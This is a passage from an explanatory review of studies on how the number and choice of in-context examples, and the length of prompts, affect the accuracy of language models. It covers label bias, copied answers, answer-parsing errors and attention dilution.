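| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

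Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout did best without examples. Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points with two examples but lost nearly all of that gain with eight. The gains of the Gemini and GPT models could be due to chance, since the test had only 200 articles. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming a gain of 4 points would take at least 700 articles.

The drops are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test articles. The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.3 70B runs from 0.86 to 0.94 with no examples and from 0.57 to 0.69 with two. But the intervals don't account for the choice of examples. Each count used one fixed set, so an unlucky pair would look the same as a harmful effect of using two examples. The order of the examples also matters. According to *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025), Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that reordering the same examples moved accuracy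 by about 15 points either way on reasoning tasks. Dwivedi and Soni sorted the examples by class in every prompt, which kept the order constant but did not remove its effect on the scores.

Most of the example counts also fit a four-class task badly. With one, two or three examples, at least one class has none. With five, one class has two examples and the others have one each. Eight examples allow two per class, but sorting them by class means every prompt ends with two examples of the same class.

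### An error in reading the answers

Part of the drop in Llama 3.3 70B's original scores came from the parser, the program that extracts a label from the model's answer. The first parser could not read 62% of the answers with two examples and 76% with five, and the scores were 0.37 and 0.26. A second parser raised the scores to 0.635 and 0.785, the values in the table. Dwivedi and Soni explain that the model had started to write whole sentences, and they give an example that ends by naming "World".

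This explanation doesn't fit the other details. The printed sentence is longer than the 20 tokens they allowed for an answer. The first parser, as printed, would have accepted it, because it looks for a class name anywhere in the text. The only answers that the second parser accepts and the first rejects are other spellings of "Science/Technology". That label is right for about a quarter of the articles, so the score with five examples could not have reached 0.785 if three quarters of the answers had been variants of it. The program they ran probably differed from the one they printed.

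The corrected scores may still contain such errors. The second parser takes the first class name it finds, so if an answer mentions business before settling on World, the parser would record it as Business. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples make the 70B model deliberate, but they did not test this. They also suggest that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy collapsed at eight examples because the longer prompt overwhelmed the model. That is unlikely, because eight short news items take up less than 1% of its 128,000-token window.

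The study shows that a particular handful of examples can give much lower accuracy than an instruction alone, and that a procedure that hurts one model can help another. It can't show that two is a bad number of examples for Llama 3.3 70B, because a different pair might have scored much higher.

### Software requirements and altered arithmetic

*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 0 to 160 examples. The task was to sort software requirements into functional ones, which state what a program must do, and non-functional ones, which state how well it must do it, such as how fast or how securely. The researchers chose the examples at random, by similarity of meaning, or by shared distinctive words, and cycled through the classes so that rare ones also appeared. Choosing by shared words worked best for almost every model.

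On the larger of the two datasets, accuracy peaked at about 5 to 20 examples for most models. It then declined slowly for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and stayed level for DeepSeek-V3. Mistral 7B kept improving, while Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. On the smaller dataset, with more than 20 examples, Llama 3.2 3B either labeled everything functional or guessed.

The effect of adding examples also depended on the number of classes and the choice of labels. With 12 classes, the performance of the two Llama models and Gemma fell steeply, but DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples. Tang and colleagues then relabelled the dataset using the 2023 version of the standard that defines the classes. After this change, all seven models peaked with fewer examples, perhaps because the new labels matched what they had learned in training. The Bayesian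 account explains why gains stop earlier on a familiar task, but the decline that follows must have a separate cause.

Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, used ordinary arithmetic except that addition comes before multiplication, so 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20. They report that accuracy leveled off at around 10 examples and in most cases declined beyond 50. The evidence for the decline is limited because they describe it in the text but plot only part of it, and elsewhere they say they tested 0 to 50 examples.

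Their results at exactly 10 examples are more informative. The table shows accuracy on three of their five sets of 200 problems for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which writes out a long solution before answering.

| Problems | No examples | 10 random examples | 10 selected examples | 10 selected easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 95.5 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| Harder, up to two levels of brackets | 67.5 | 66.5 | 79.0 | 87.0 |
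| Harder still, longer expressions | 36.0 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 61.0 |

Fioravanti and colleagues selected examples by running the model on practice problems and keeping those it got wrong, together with step-by-step solutions. On the easiest set, ten random examples lowered accuracy by 15 points, or 30 problems out of 200, while ten selected ones barely lowered it. On the hardest set in the table, even random examples helped. They ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, but with the count fixed at 10, the choice of examples changed accuracy by up to 20 points.

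### Bias toward certain labels

In classification, examples can bias a model toward particular labels. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists three such biases, which Zhao and colleagues described in 2021. Majority-label bias favors the most common label in the prompt, recency bias favors the label near the end, and common-token bias favors words that are frequent in ordinary text.

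In an invented case, a model without examples gives an article about a company a probability of 0.6 for Business, 0.3 for World and 0.05 for each of the other two classes. Adding two examples labelled World triples the weight of World. The weights become 0.6, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives World a probability of 56% and Business 38%, so the model wrongly answers World. If the model had started at 0.95 for Business, tripling the weight of World would not have changed the answer. Label bias therefore lowers accuracy on borderline cases, which are common in tasks with overlapping classes.

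*BiasICL* (2025) measured majority-label bias in models that accept images. With the number of examples fixed, raising the share with a positive label made the models call more skin lesions malignant and report a collapsed lung in more chest X-rays. Both increases were almost linear. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) tested models on film-review sentiment with four examples and found a weaker majority effect in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

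Balancing the labels doesn't always help. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) mainly concerns diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes, but it also covers Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, which write from left to right. With eight examples split evenly between two alternating labels, Llama-3's answers collapsed onto one label for 13 of the 18 label pairs on which its answers were readable. Qwen3.5's did so for 7 of 20. When a model's bias toward one label word was strong enough, no arrangement of the examples removed it. Adding examples had no consistent effect. On the pair "safe" and "unsafe", Llama-3 slowly recovered with more examples, while Qwen3.5 stayed biased at every count.

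Missing classes create a similar bias. An induction head raises the probability of labels that have already appeared after "Category:", so a class without an example doesn't get this increase. Small random sets often miss a class. With four equally common classes, five random examples include all four only 23% of the time, eight examples 62% and ten examples 78%. Dwivedi and Soni published scores for each class only as averages over all example counts, so readers can't tell whether Llama 3.3 70B's answers drifted toward the two classes in its two-example prompt.

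### Examples that fit more than one rule

A few examples can also suggest the wrong task. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Each pair fits both "capital" and "largest city", so Washington and New York are both reasonable answers, and replacing one pair can change which one the model gives. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would make it clear that the task is to name the largest city.

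Tong and colleagues turn this into an upper bound on the error:

```
error on a new prompt  ≤  constant × κ^(L²) × worst error on training prompts
```

Here κ, which is greater than 1, grows with the distance between the new prompt and those the model saw in training. L measures how sharply the error can change as one prompt gradually turns into another. Ambiguous examples make L large, and the bound loosens very quickly as L grows because L is squared in the exponent. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so accuracy can fall when L is large but doesn't have to.

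They also prove that the influence of the instruction's wording generally shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, unless the prompt repeats different wrong instructions alongside the examples. With one or two examples, the wording still matters a great deal, so a low point in accuracy at two examples may be specific to one template. This is another reason to distrust curves based on a single prompt.

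### Worked solutions in mathematics

For reasoning tasks, an example often includes a worked solution, or chain of thought, as well as the answer. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three small models attempt each training problem five times and kept the successful solutions. For each test problem, they put three of these solutions, chosen at random, into the prompt. The comparison prompt had no examples and, on most tasks, just asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the score without examples, then the score with three.

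| Task | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| Questions across several documents (HotpotQA) | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| Finding a name in a list (MiddleMatch) | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
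| Operating simulated apps (AppWorld) | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

On MATH500, the same procedure lowered Ministral's score by 19 points and raised Gemma's by 10. Gemma's gain probably came from formatting. The scoring program looked for the final answer inside a box, and Gemma often failed to write one. When Zhang and colleagues had a larger model pick out the final answers from Gemma's failed responses, its score without examples rose from 67.7 to about 91. They did not repeat this check with the three examples in the prompt. The examples may have taught Gemma only to use the box, and may even have made its mathematics worse.

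Ministral made a different kind of error. With three examples in the prompt, 15.1% of its responses were wrong and matched the answer to one of the examples, apparently because the model had solved that example instead of the problem it was given. These errors could account for most of the 19-point loss, although Ministral would have got some of those problems wrong anyway.

The copying became much worse with longer solutions. Zhang and colleagues replaced the random examples with similar problems that the model had solved on some attempts and failed on others. Such problems tend to have long solutions.

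| Examples for Ministral | Prompt length in tokens | Accuracy | Answers matching an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1% |
| 1 similar, long | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9% |
| 3 similar, long | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3% |

They say accuracy falls mainly because long prompts impair reasoning and because the examples distract the model from the problem it is meant to solve. As evidence for the first cause, they cut the three long examples to one, which made the prompt as long as one with three random examples and restored the accuracy. But the cut also removed two problems that Ministral could mistake for the question, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two causes.

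### Padding a good example

To separate the effect of length from that of quality, Zhang and colleagues built near-ideal examples. They paraphrased each MATH500 problem into a new one that could be solved the same way, checked the results by majority vote, and kept 318 pairs. A single matching example led to higher accuracy than no examples or unrelated ones, so good examples help with reasoning.

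Zhang and colleagues then lengthened the prompt, either by repeating the matching example or by adding unrelated ones. Accuracy at first rose further with both methods, but as the prompt kept growing, it fell below that of all three starting prompts, including the one with no examples. They conclude that length alone can push accuracy below the starting point, because the repeated version added only copies of a perfectly relevant example.

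Repetition lengthens the prompt and also makes copying more likely, as Yan and colleagues found with LLaMA-7B. Zhang and colleagues had removed pairs with identical final answers, so copying the answer from the matching example would give a wrong answer to the test problem. Copying could therefore explain some of the later fall in accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues give no copying rate for this experiment. The unrelated examples don't have this confound, though they dilute the prompt as well as lengthening it.

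### Displacing what the model already does well

Examples can also lead a model to look for a pattern in the numbers instead of recalling and applying a formula it knows. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts for scientific calculations with and without ten examples, each consisting only of inputs and an output. Across five sets of results, adding the examples lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 72.7% in one and from 66.0% to 59.8% in another. Accuracy hardly changed in two, and it rose from 55.3% to 68.7% in the set that started lowest.

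When each example included a full derivation for a different problem in the same field, the two results that had fallen recovered to 77.5% and 62.2%, still below their scores without examples. Derivations for the same type of problem raised all five results above 98%, since the model could copy the procedure.

Models that already reason at length seem especially prone to this loss. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that adding worked solutions lowered the accuracy of every reasoning model tested on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond. Adding more examples lowered it further, even though the researchers had retrieved examples relevant to each question. Examples also lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model on the easiest altered arithmetic problems, 95.5% of which it answered correctly without them.

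Examples are less likely to lower the accuracy of weaker models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B reasoned best without examples, while the smaller Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B improved significantly with them. For the stronger models, the examples mainly showed the format of the answer. But this pattern does not reliably predict individual results. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports no consistent trend between zero and five examples for six models on problems that combine logic and arithmetic.

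Strong models still gain from examples when the task is new to them. Matsutani and colleagues ran their hidden-grid task on three commercial models. GPT-6.1-Terra, with its separate reasoning switched off, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. The model had no familiar method for working out which fruit lay where, so there was little existing skill for the examples to displace.

### A theory of examples and reasoning steps

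Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, work out a case in which more examples hurt a model that reasons in steps. The task is linear regression, in which the model has to find D unknown coefficients from L examples. It writes down an estimate, reads the examples and the estimate again, writes a better one, and so on. After t steps the remaining error is:

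```
w − ŵ_t  =  (I − (1/α) A S)^t  w          α = L / D
```

Here w holds the true coefficients and ŵ_t the estimate. S is computed from the example inputs, I is the identity matrix, and A is the correction rule that the model learned in training. If the matrix in brackets shrinks the error in every direction, more steps help or do no harm. If it stretches the error in some direction, each further step increases the error in that direction.

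Which of these happens depends on τ, the number of training tasks divided by D. It has to exceed a threshold, which for noise-free training tasks simplifies to:

```
threshold  =  1 + (3α + 1) / (1 − α)          fewer examples than unknowns
threshold  =  1 + (α + 3) / (α (α − 1))       more examples than unknowns
```

The threshold is highest when the number of examples is close to the number of unknowns. For 50 unknowns and 500 training tasks, τ is 10, and the formulas give approximately the following results. The model would get an error of 1 by always guessing zero.

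| Examples | α | Threshold for τ | Error after very many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 6 | settles at 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 18 | grows without limit |
| 100 | 2 | 3.5 | shrinks to 0 |

Going from 25 to 40 examples therefore makes a long chain of reasoning fail, and going on to 100 makes it work again. After only a few steps, 40 examples may still give higher accuracy than 25. With more varied training, τ would pass the threshold and accuracy would no longer drop between 25 and 40 examples.

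Takanami and Pehlevan mainly study the number of reasoning steps, and their derivation is not fully rigorous. They found the same broad pattern in experiments with softmax attention, the kind that language models use. Their theory offers one possible reason why worked examples and long reasoning can work badly together, but its examples are noise-free pairs of numbers, and nothing in it corresponds to Ministral answering the wrong question.

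### Choosing a number

Dwivedi and Soni describe three to five examples as a common rule of thumb. In their results, two of the five models did best with none and another with eight. They recommend leaving examples out if a model scores above 0.85 without them and adding one or two if it scores below 0.70. These cut-offs come from one dataset with four classes, so they are a weak guide to other tasks. Google's advice to try hundreds or thousands of examples is better suited to tasks with many categories, such as Banking-77.

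Their other recommendation, to test a few example counts on separate data before choosing one, is sounder, provided that each count is tested with several different sets of examples in several orders. Otherwise the comparison mostly reflects whether one set happened to be good or bad. In classification, a count that is a multiple of the number of classes lets each class have the same number of examples, so four and eight are fairer tests than three and five on AG News, which has four classes.

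The prompt without examples also needs a clear instruction about the form of the answer, and someone has to read a sample of the raw outputs. Gemma's score of 67.7 on MATH500 and Llama 3.3 70B's score of 0.26 on AG News looked like failures at the task, but they were low largely because of how the program extracted the answers.

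## Why long prompts lose accuracy

Prompt length explains few of the drops in accuracy that come after a handful of examples, but it matters more in prompts of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. On many tasks, accuracy levels off as these prompts grow, then falls once they pass the context-length ceiling. The ceiling depends on the model, the task and the kind of example, so developers can't publish a single figure for each model as they can for the size of its context window.

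### A million tokens of translations

The clearest measurement of the effect of examples themselves comes from *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, published in February 2026. It tested two open models that accept about a million tokens: a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, and Nemotron UltraLong, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The models translated sentences between English and two languages of Indonesia, Javanese and Sundanese. The researchers started with no examples, then gave the models 128 tokens of them and doubled the amount repeatedly up to 1,048,576. One prompt printed in the paper, with a budget of 1,024 tokens, holds eight sentence pairs, so 16,000 tokens is roughly 130 pairs and a million is roughly 8,000.

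The table shows results when the examples are English sentences paired with Javanese or Sundanese ones. The scores are chrF++, which measures how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Direction | Model | No examples | Best score | Tokens of examples at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese to English | Qwen | 0.400 | 0.439 | 262,000 |
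| Javanese to English | Nemotron | 0.487 | 0.517 | 8,000 |
| English to Javanese | Qwen | 0.298 | 0.325 | 65,000 |
| English to Javanese | Nemotron | 0.358 | 0.399 | 32,000 |
| Sundanese to English | Qwen | 0.406 | 0.447 | 262,000 |
| Sundanese to English | Nemotron | 0.462 | 0.497 | 16,000 |
| English to Sundanese | Qwen | 0.301 | 0.325 | 131,000 |
| English to Sundanese | Nemotron | 0.323 | 0.358 | 32,000 |

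Scores leveled off at 16,000 to 65,000 tokens and dropped when the examples filled between half and all of the context window. With thousands of examples in the prompt, some of Qwen's scores fell close to or below its zero-shot level.

The researchers also write that scores peak at 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, but their figures for Qwen don't fit this. Across all directions and kinds of example, Qwen's chrF++ was highest at 131,000 or 262,000 tokens in 13 of 16 cases, while Nemotron's was highest at 32,000 tokens or fewer in 15 of 16. A nearly flat curve would explain the mismatch, since tiny gains after 65,000 tokens can move the maximum, and chance partly decides which length scores best. The tested lengths also double at each step, so the next one after 262,000 is 524,000, and Qwen's ceiling could be anywhere between a quarter and half of its window.

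The ceiling also depended on the kind of text. With ordinary web text in Javanese or Sundanese and no translations, Nemotron did best at 256 to 2,000 tokens and gained least. Instructions with answers, all in the one language, helped about as much as at least one of the two kinds of sentence pair, which used either English or Indonesian as the other language. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from seeing the language in a question-and-answer format, with or without translations.

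Near the limit of its context window, Qwen also began to write much longer outputs, but cutting them short hardly changed the scores. Choosing examples at random instead of taking the first ones in the file also made no significant difference, although the researchers did not control which pairs were closest to the question. The examples were imperfect because GPT-5 had produced the English and Indonesian sides. In one printed pair, the Javanese sentence opens with an English instruction that is missing from the paired sentence.

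### Patterns that more data should make clearer

A translation model may have little more to learn after a few hundred sentences, so a better test uses a hidden rule that the model can infer only from the prompt, where each further observation adds information. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 models on six such tasks. In one, two simulated players each follow a hidden rock-paper-scissors strategy, such as being more likely to repeat a move that has just won. The model reads a long record of their games and estimates the probability of each player's next moves. In another, it reads a strong chess player's past games and predicts that player's move in a position the player has not faced before. In the other four, it ranks scientific papers by an imaginary conference organizer's hidden preferences, predicts market movements from numbers or from social media posts, and forecasts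 world events.

A perfect learner would do better on these tasks as the prompt grew. The table shows seven of the rows that Yen and colleagues report. Each score is a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all models and lengths, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
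| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −1.16 |
| Simple guessing rule | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma improved up to 64,000 tokens and then declined slightly, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined throughout. Across all 30 models, Yen and colleagues found a statistically significant decline from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and only a few models used the additional observations.

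Small changes within a row mean little for the commercial models, because the researchers could afford to test each one on only 50 questions per task. Scores on a multiple-choice task are therefore uncertain by about 6 percentage points, and the uncertainty in the social media task alone can shift the six-task average by almost 0.2. The ranking task also gets harder with length because longer prompts ask about more papers, which probably explains why the guessing rule scores lower as well. The two market tasks may contain little to learn, since the average score across all models and lengths was about 23%, and always giving the same one of the five answers scores 20%.

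The largest drops in accuracy, of up to 80% on some tasks, occurred partly because the researchers allowed models that reason at length an extra 16,000 tokens. Added to a 128,000-token prompt, this exceeded the limit of some of these models. Other failures came from the reasoning. On one market question, GPT-OSS-120B answered with the last number in the data because that had been the answer in two examples. It ignored the remaining examples and got the answer wrong.

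Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy also fell as prompts got longer on a different kind of task. Their benchmark, CL-bench, asks a model to apply material it can't have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual of an invented drone system. Without the material, the one model they checked solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion on a list of 16.6 on average, so a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

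Dou and colleagues break down CL-bench results by input length, and every model they discuss there solved fewer tasks as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest. However, the longer inputs come from different tasks, which are probably harder. The category in which models must discover a law from data has the longest inputs, at 16,700 tokens on average, and the lowest solve rate, 11.8%. The paper also labels its longest group "120K+", although its own statistics give a maximum of 65,000 tokens. CL-bench therefore shows that long, unfamiliar material is hard for models to use, but it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

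### The same problem with more text around it

To measure the effect of length, researchers have to keep the problem fixed and change only the amount of text around it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, did this by splitting each problem into evidence, which contains everything the model needs, and a question. Between the two they inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of filler:

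```
[evidence]  [filler]  [question]
```

They tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), programming problems (HumanEval) and an artificial task in which the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the model has to add three of them. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The first filler was a collection of essays. In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to copy the evidence and question word for word, to check whether the models could still find that text.

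The models could mostly still copy the problems from long prompts, even when they solved fewer of them. With about 7,000 tokens of input, the share of sums problems that Llama copied perfectly had fallen by 8 percentage points, while its accuracy on the sums had fallen by 59 points from 96%. On the exam questions, it copied 970 of 1,000 problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, as many as without filler, but its accuracy still dropped by 24.2 points. Du and colleagues reported overall losses of 13.9% to 85%.

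The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy losses were smaller but still reached 48 points for Llama on the sums and 30 for Mistral on school mathematics. In one case, the evidence was that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, and the task was to find x3, which is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, a model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

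Finally, they masked the filler, which means that no token could attend to it. The model then processed exactly the tokens of the short problem, with a gap in the numbering of their positions. Accuracy in percent still fell:

| Model | Task | No filler | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of variables | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 |
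| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Programming | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Sums of variables | 66.0 | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B | School mathematics | 64.5 | 59.7 | 49.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Exam questions | 53.8 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Programming | 34.8 | 26.3 | 26.9 |

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. The figures for Claude are doubtful, since the published rows for sums and programming are identical.

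Du and colleagues' filler contains nothing useful, whereas each example in a many-shot prompt might help, so any conclusion about many-shot prompts is an inference. The inference is still reasonable for tasks like sorting the bank's messages, where models seem to rely on the few examples closest to the question. For any one question, most of a thousand examples would then act much like filler. The padding test on worked solutions, in which accuracy eventually fell below the zero-shot score, also supports the inference.

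### Failure to find the relevant text

A model can't use an example that it can't find, and many tests of long prompts measure only this ability by hiding a fact in a long text and asking for it. Models now do very well on such tests. Yen and colleagues report that Gemma 4 31B scored 100.0% with 8,000 tokens and 99.1% with 128,000, and that the commercial models were close to perfect at 512,000 tokens. But at that length, many of the same models barely beat simple guessing rules on the pattern tasks, so finding a stated fact is evidently not what limits them on those tasks.

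The copying test of Du and colleagues supports the same conclusion, with one reservation. A model that copies the evidence when told to can find it, but it may still have failed to look for it in the separate run where it solved the problem without that instruction. The masked runs partly address this objection, because they left the model only the evidence to attend to.

Finding a relevant example is also harder than finding a fact. The question in a recall test usually repeats words from the passage that contains the answer, but a customer's message about money missing from an account may share no distinctive words with the most helpful example in the prompt. A model with near-perfect recall on these tests may therefore still miss the right example among thousands.

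### Attention spread over more tokens

*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* suggests that each token's attention gets thinner as examples accumulate, which follows from the attention formula. Suppose one relevant token has a comparison score of 9 and every irrelevant token has a score of 0. The relevant token's share is:

```
share  =  e⁹ / (e⁹ + number of irrelevant tokens)

      1,000 irrelevant tokens:   89%
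     10,000 irrelevant tokens:   45%
    100,000 irrelevant tokens:    7.5%
```

The model can compensate by scoring the relevant token higher. Because the formula is exponential, the score only has to rise from 9 to 13.6 to keep the share at 89% with 100,000 irrelevant tokens. Models that have learned to produce such high scores for an exact match would do well on recall tests. Dilution should do more harm when a judgment depends on many moderately relevant examples, because the model has no single token to pick out.

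The translation researchers did not measure attention. Du and colleagues came closer to testing whether divided attention lowers accuracy. They moved the spaces to before the evidence, so that the evidence came directly before the question at every length. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The problem was the same and the evidence was still next to the question, but the model had 30,000 more tokens to divide its attention among.

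Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because masked tokens receive no attention and masking still did not restore the accuracy. On the programming problems, Llama lost 50 points with masked tokens and 19.4 with spaces. One possible reason for the difference is that information can move from the evidence to a space in one layer and from that space to the question in the next, while a masked gap blocks this route.

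### Position and distance

A text's position in the prompt also matters. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models use information from the middle of a long prompt less well than information from the beginning or end. This can't explain the losses that Du and colleagues measured, because they put the evidence at the very beginning or directly before the question, the two best positions. But in a prompt full of examples, most examples are necessarily in the middle.

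The masked runs point to a more specific cause. Llama, Mistral and most other current models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles that grow with the token's place in the text. When the model compares the query of token j with the key of token i, only the difference between the two rotations remains:

```
score(j, i)  =  query_j · R(i − j) key_i
```

Here R(i − j) is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. A masked gap of 30,000 tokens changes only this distance in the comparison between question and evidence. Adding spaces before the evidence keeps the distance the same and only gives the model more tokens to attend to. Accuracy fell in both cases, so distance and dilution each seem to reduce it, at least in these two small models.

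### Too few long texts in training

The distance between tokens could affect accuracy because models see few widely separated pairs in training. A text of 32,000 tokens contains 31,000 pairs that are 1,000 tokens apart but only 2,000 that are 30,000 apart, and a text of 4,000 tokens contains none that far apart. Du and colleagues likewise attribute the losses to a bias toward familiar positions that arises in training.

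Yen and colleagues tested ProLong-8B, a relative of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers trained further on long texts. On the pattern tasks, the instruction-trained version of ProLong dropped from 0.28 at 8,000 tokens to −0.10 at 96,000, while the corresponding version of Llama dropped more, from −0.29 to −0.90. This is weak evidence that training on long texts helps, because the two models also differ in other ways.

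Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, claim to have found the exact point at which Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy collapses. Its reading comprehension score fell from 0.556 to 0.302 as the prompt grew from 40% to 50% of a 128,000-token window. Wang, Min and Zou list scarce long texts, position encoding and spread-out attention as causes but tested none of them directly.

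Their evidence for a sharp threshold is also weak. They used every text at its natural length, so each length has different texts and questions, and the longer ones may be harder. The short texts come from another dataset. The researchers say these are about 1,000 tokens long, but also that they fill 5 to 10% of the window, which would be at least 6,500 tokens. They calculate from the position encoding that a collapse should come at 49% of the window, but their formula, which multiplies the encoding's repeat length by 0.4 to 0.5, gives about half that.

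### Copying out the relevant part first

If a model can copy the evidence but can't use it when it is far from the question, it can copy the evidence out before solving the problem. Du and colleagues prompted the model to write out everything relevant to the question, then gave it a new prompt with only this text and the question. The table shows Mistral's accuracy in percent on school mathematics with essays as filler.

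| Tokens of filler | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Copy first, then answer | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

For the longest prompts, copying first recovered 31.2 points. It also added 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so some of the benefit comes from restating the problem, regardless of length. The gains were smaller with GPT-4o, ranging from 0 to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark of long prompts.

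The method depends on accurate copying. Du and colleagues did not publish RULER results for the small open models because these copied the wrong passages and then did worse than when they answered directly. They also did not try the method on examples. For the bank's messages, the model would write out the stored messages most like the new one, then classify the new one from those alone. It would be retrieving its own examples, but it would still have to read the whole long prompt for every customer.

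### Using fewer examples

The remedy that uses fewer tokens is to stop adding examples before accuracy falls. Nemotron translated best with English pairs when prompts were 8,000 to 32,000 tokens long. A full window would have used at least 30 times as many tokens and given worse translations. Retrieving examples also keeps the prompt short.

A developer can only find the prompt length where accuracy peaks by testing, since the two translation models accept prompts of the same length but peaked at very different ones. Doubling the length each time, as in the translation experiments, covers 1,000 to a million tokens in 11 runs. Accuracy often changes little near its peak, so the shortest prompt that scores within chance variation of the best is a better choice than the best-scoring one, because it costs less and leaves more room before accuracy drops.

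### Training on longer inputs

Developers can also train models on longer texts. Qwen and Nemotron were trained this way, but their million-token windows have not made a million tokens of examples useful. Such training can also make models worse on short tests. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) compared short-window and long-window versions of two published models. Phi-3 with a window of 128,000 tokens did consistently worse on short tests than Phi-3 with 4,000, and OLMo 3 with 65,000 did worse than OLMo 3 with 8,000, although the long versions had more training data.

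Published models differ in many details, so the researchers also trained their own, with 20 million to 750 million weights. Every model was trained on the same 10 billion tokens of books for the same number of steps. Only the training window varied, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. The researchers tested the models without added context. Accuracy on language understanding and general knowledge rose until the training window reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined. For predicting the next word, the best window was about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four model sizes. When the researchers kept the long sequences but removed the long-range context within them, both the rise and the decline disappeared, which suggests that the information in the longer context causes both.

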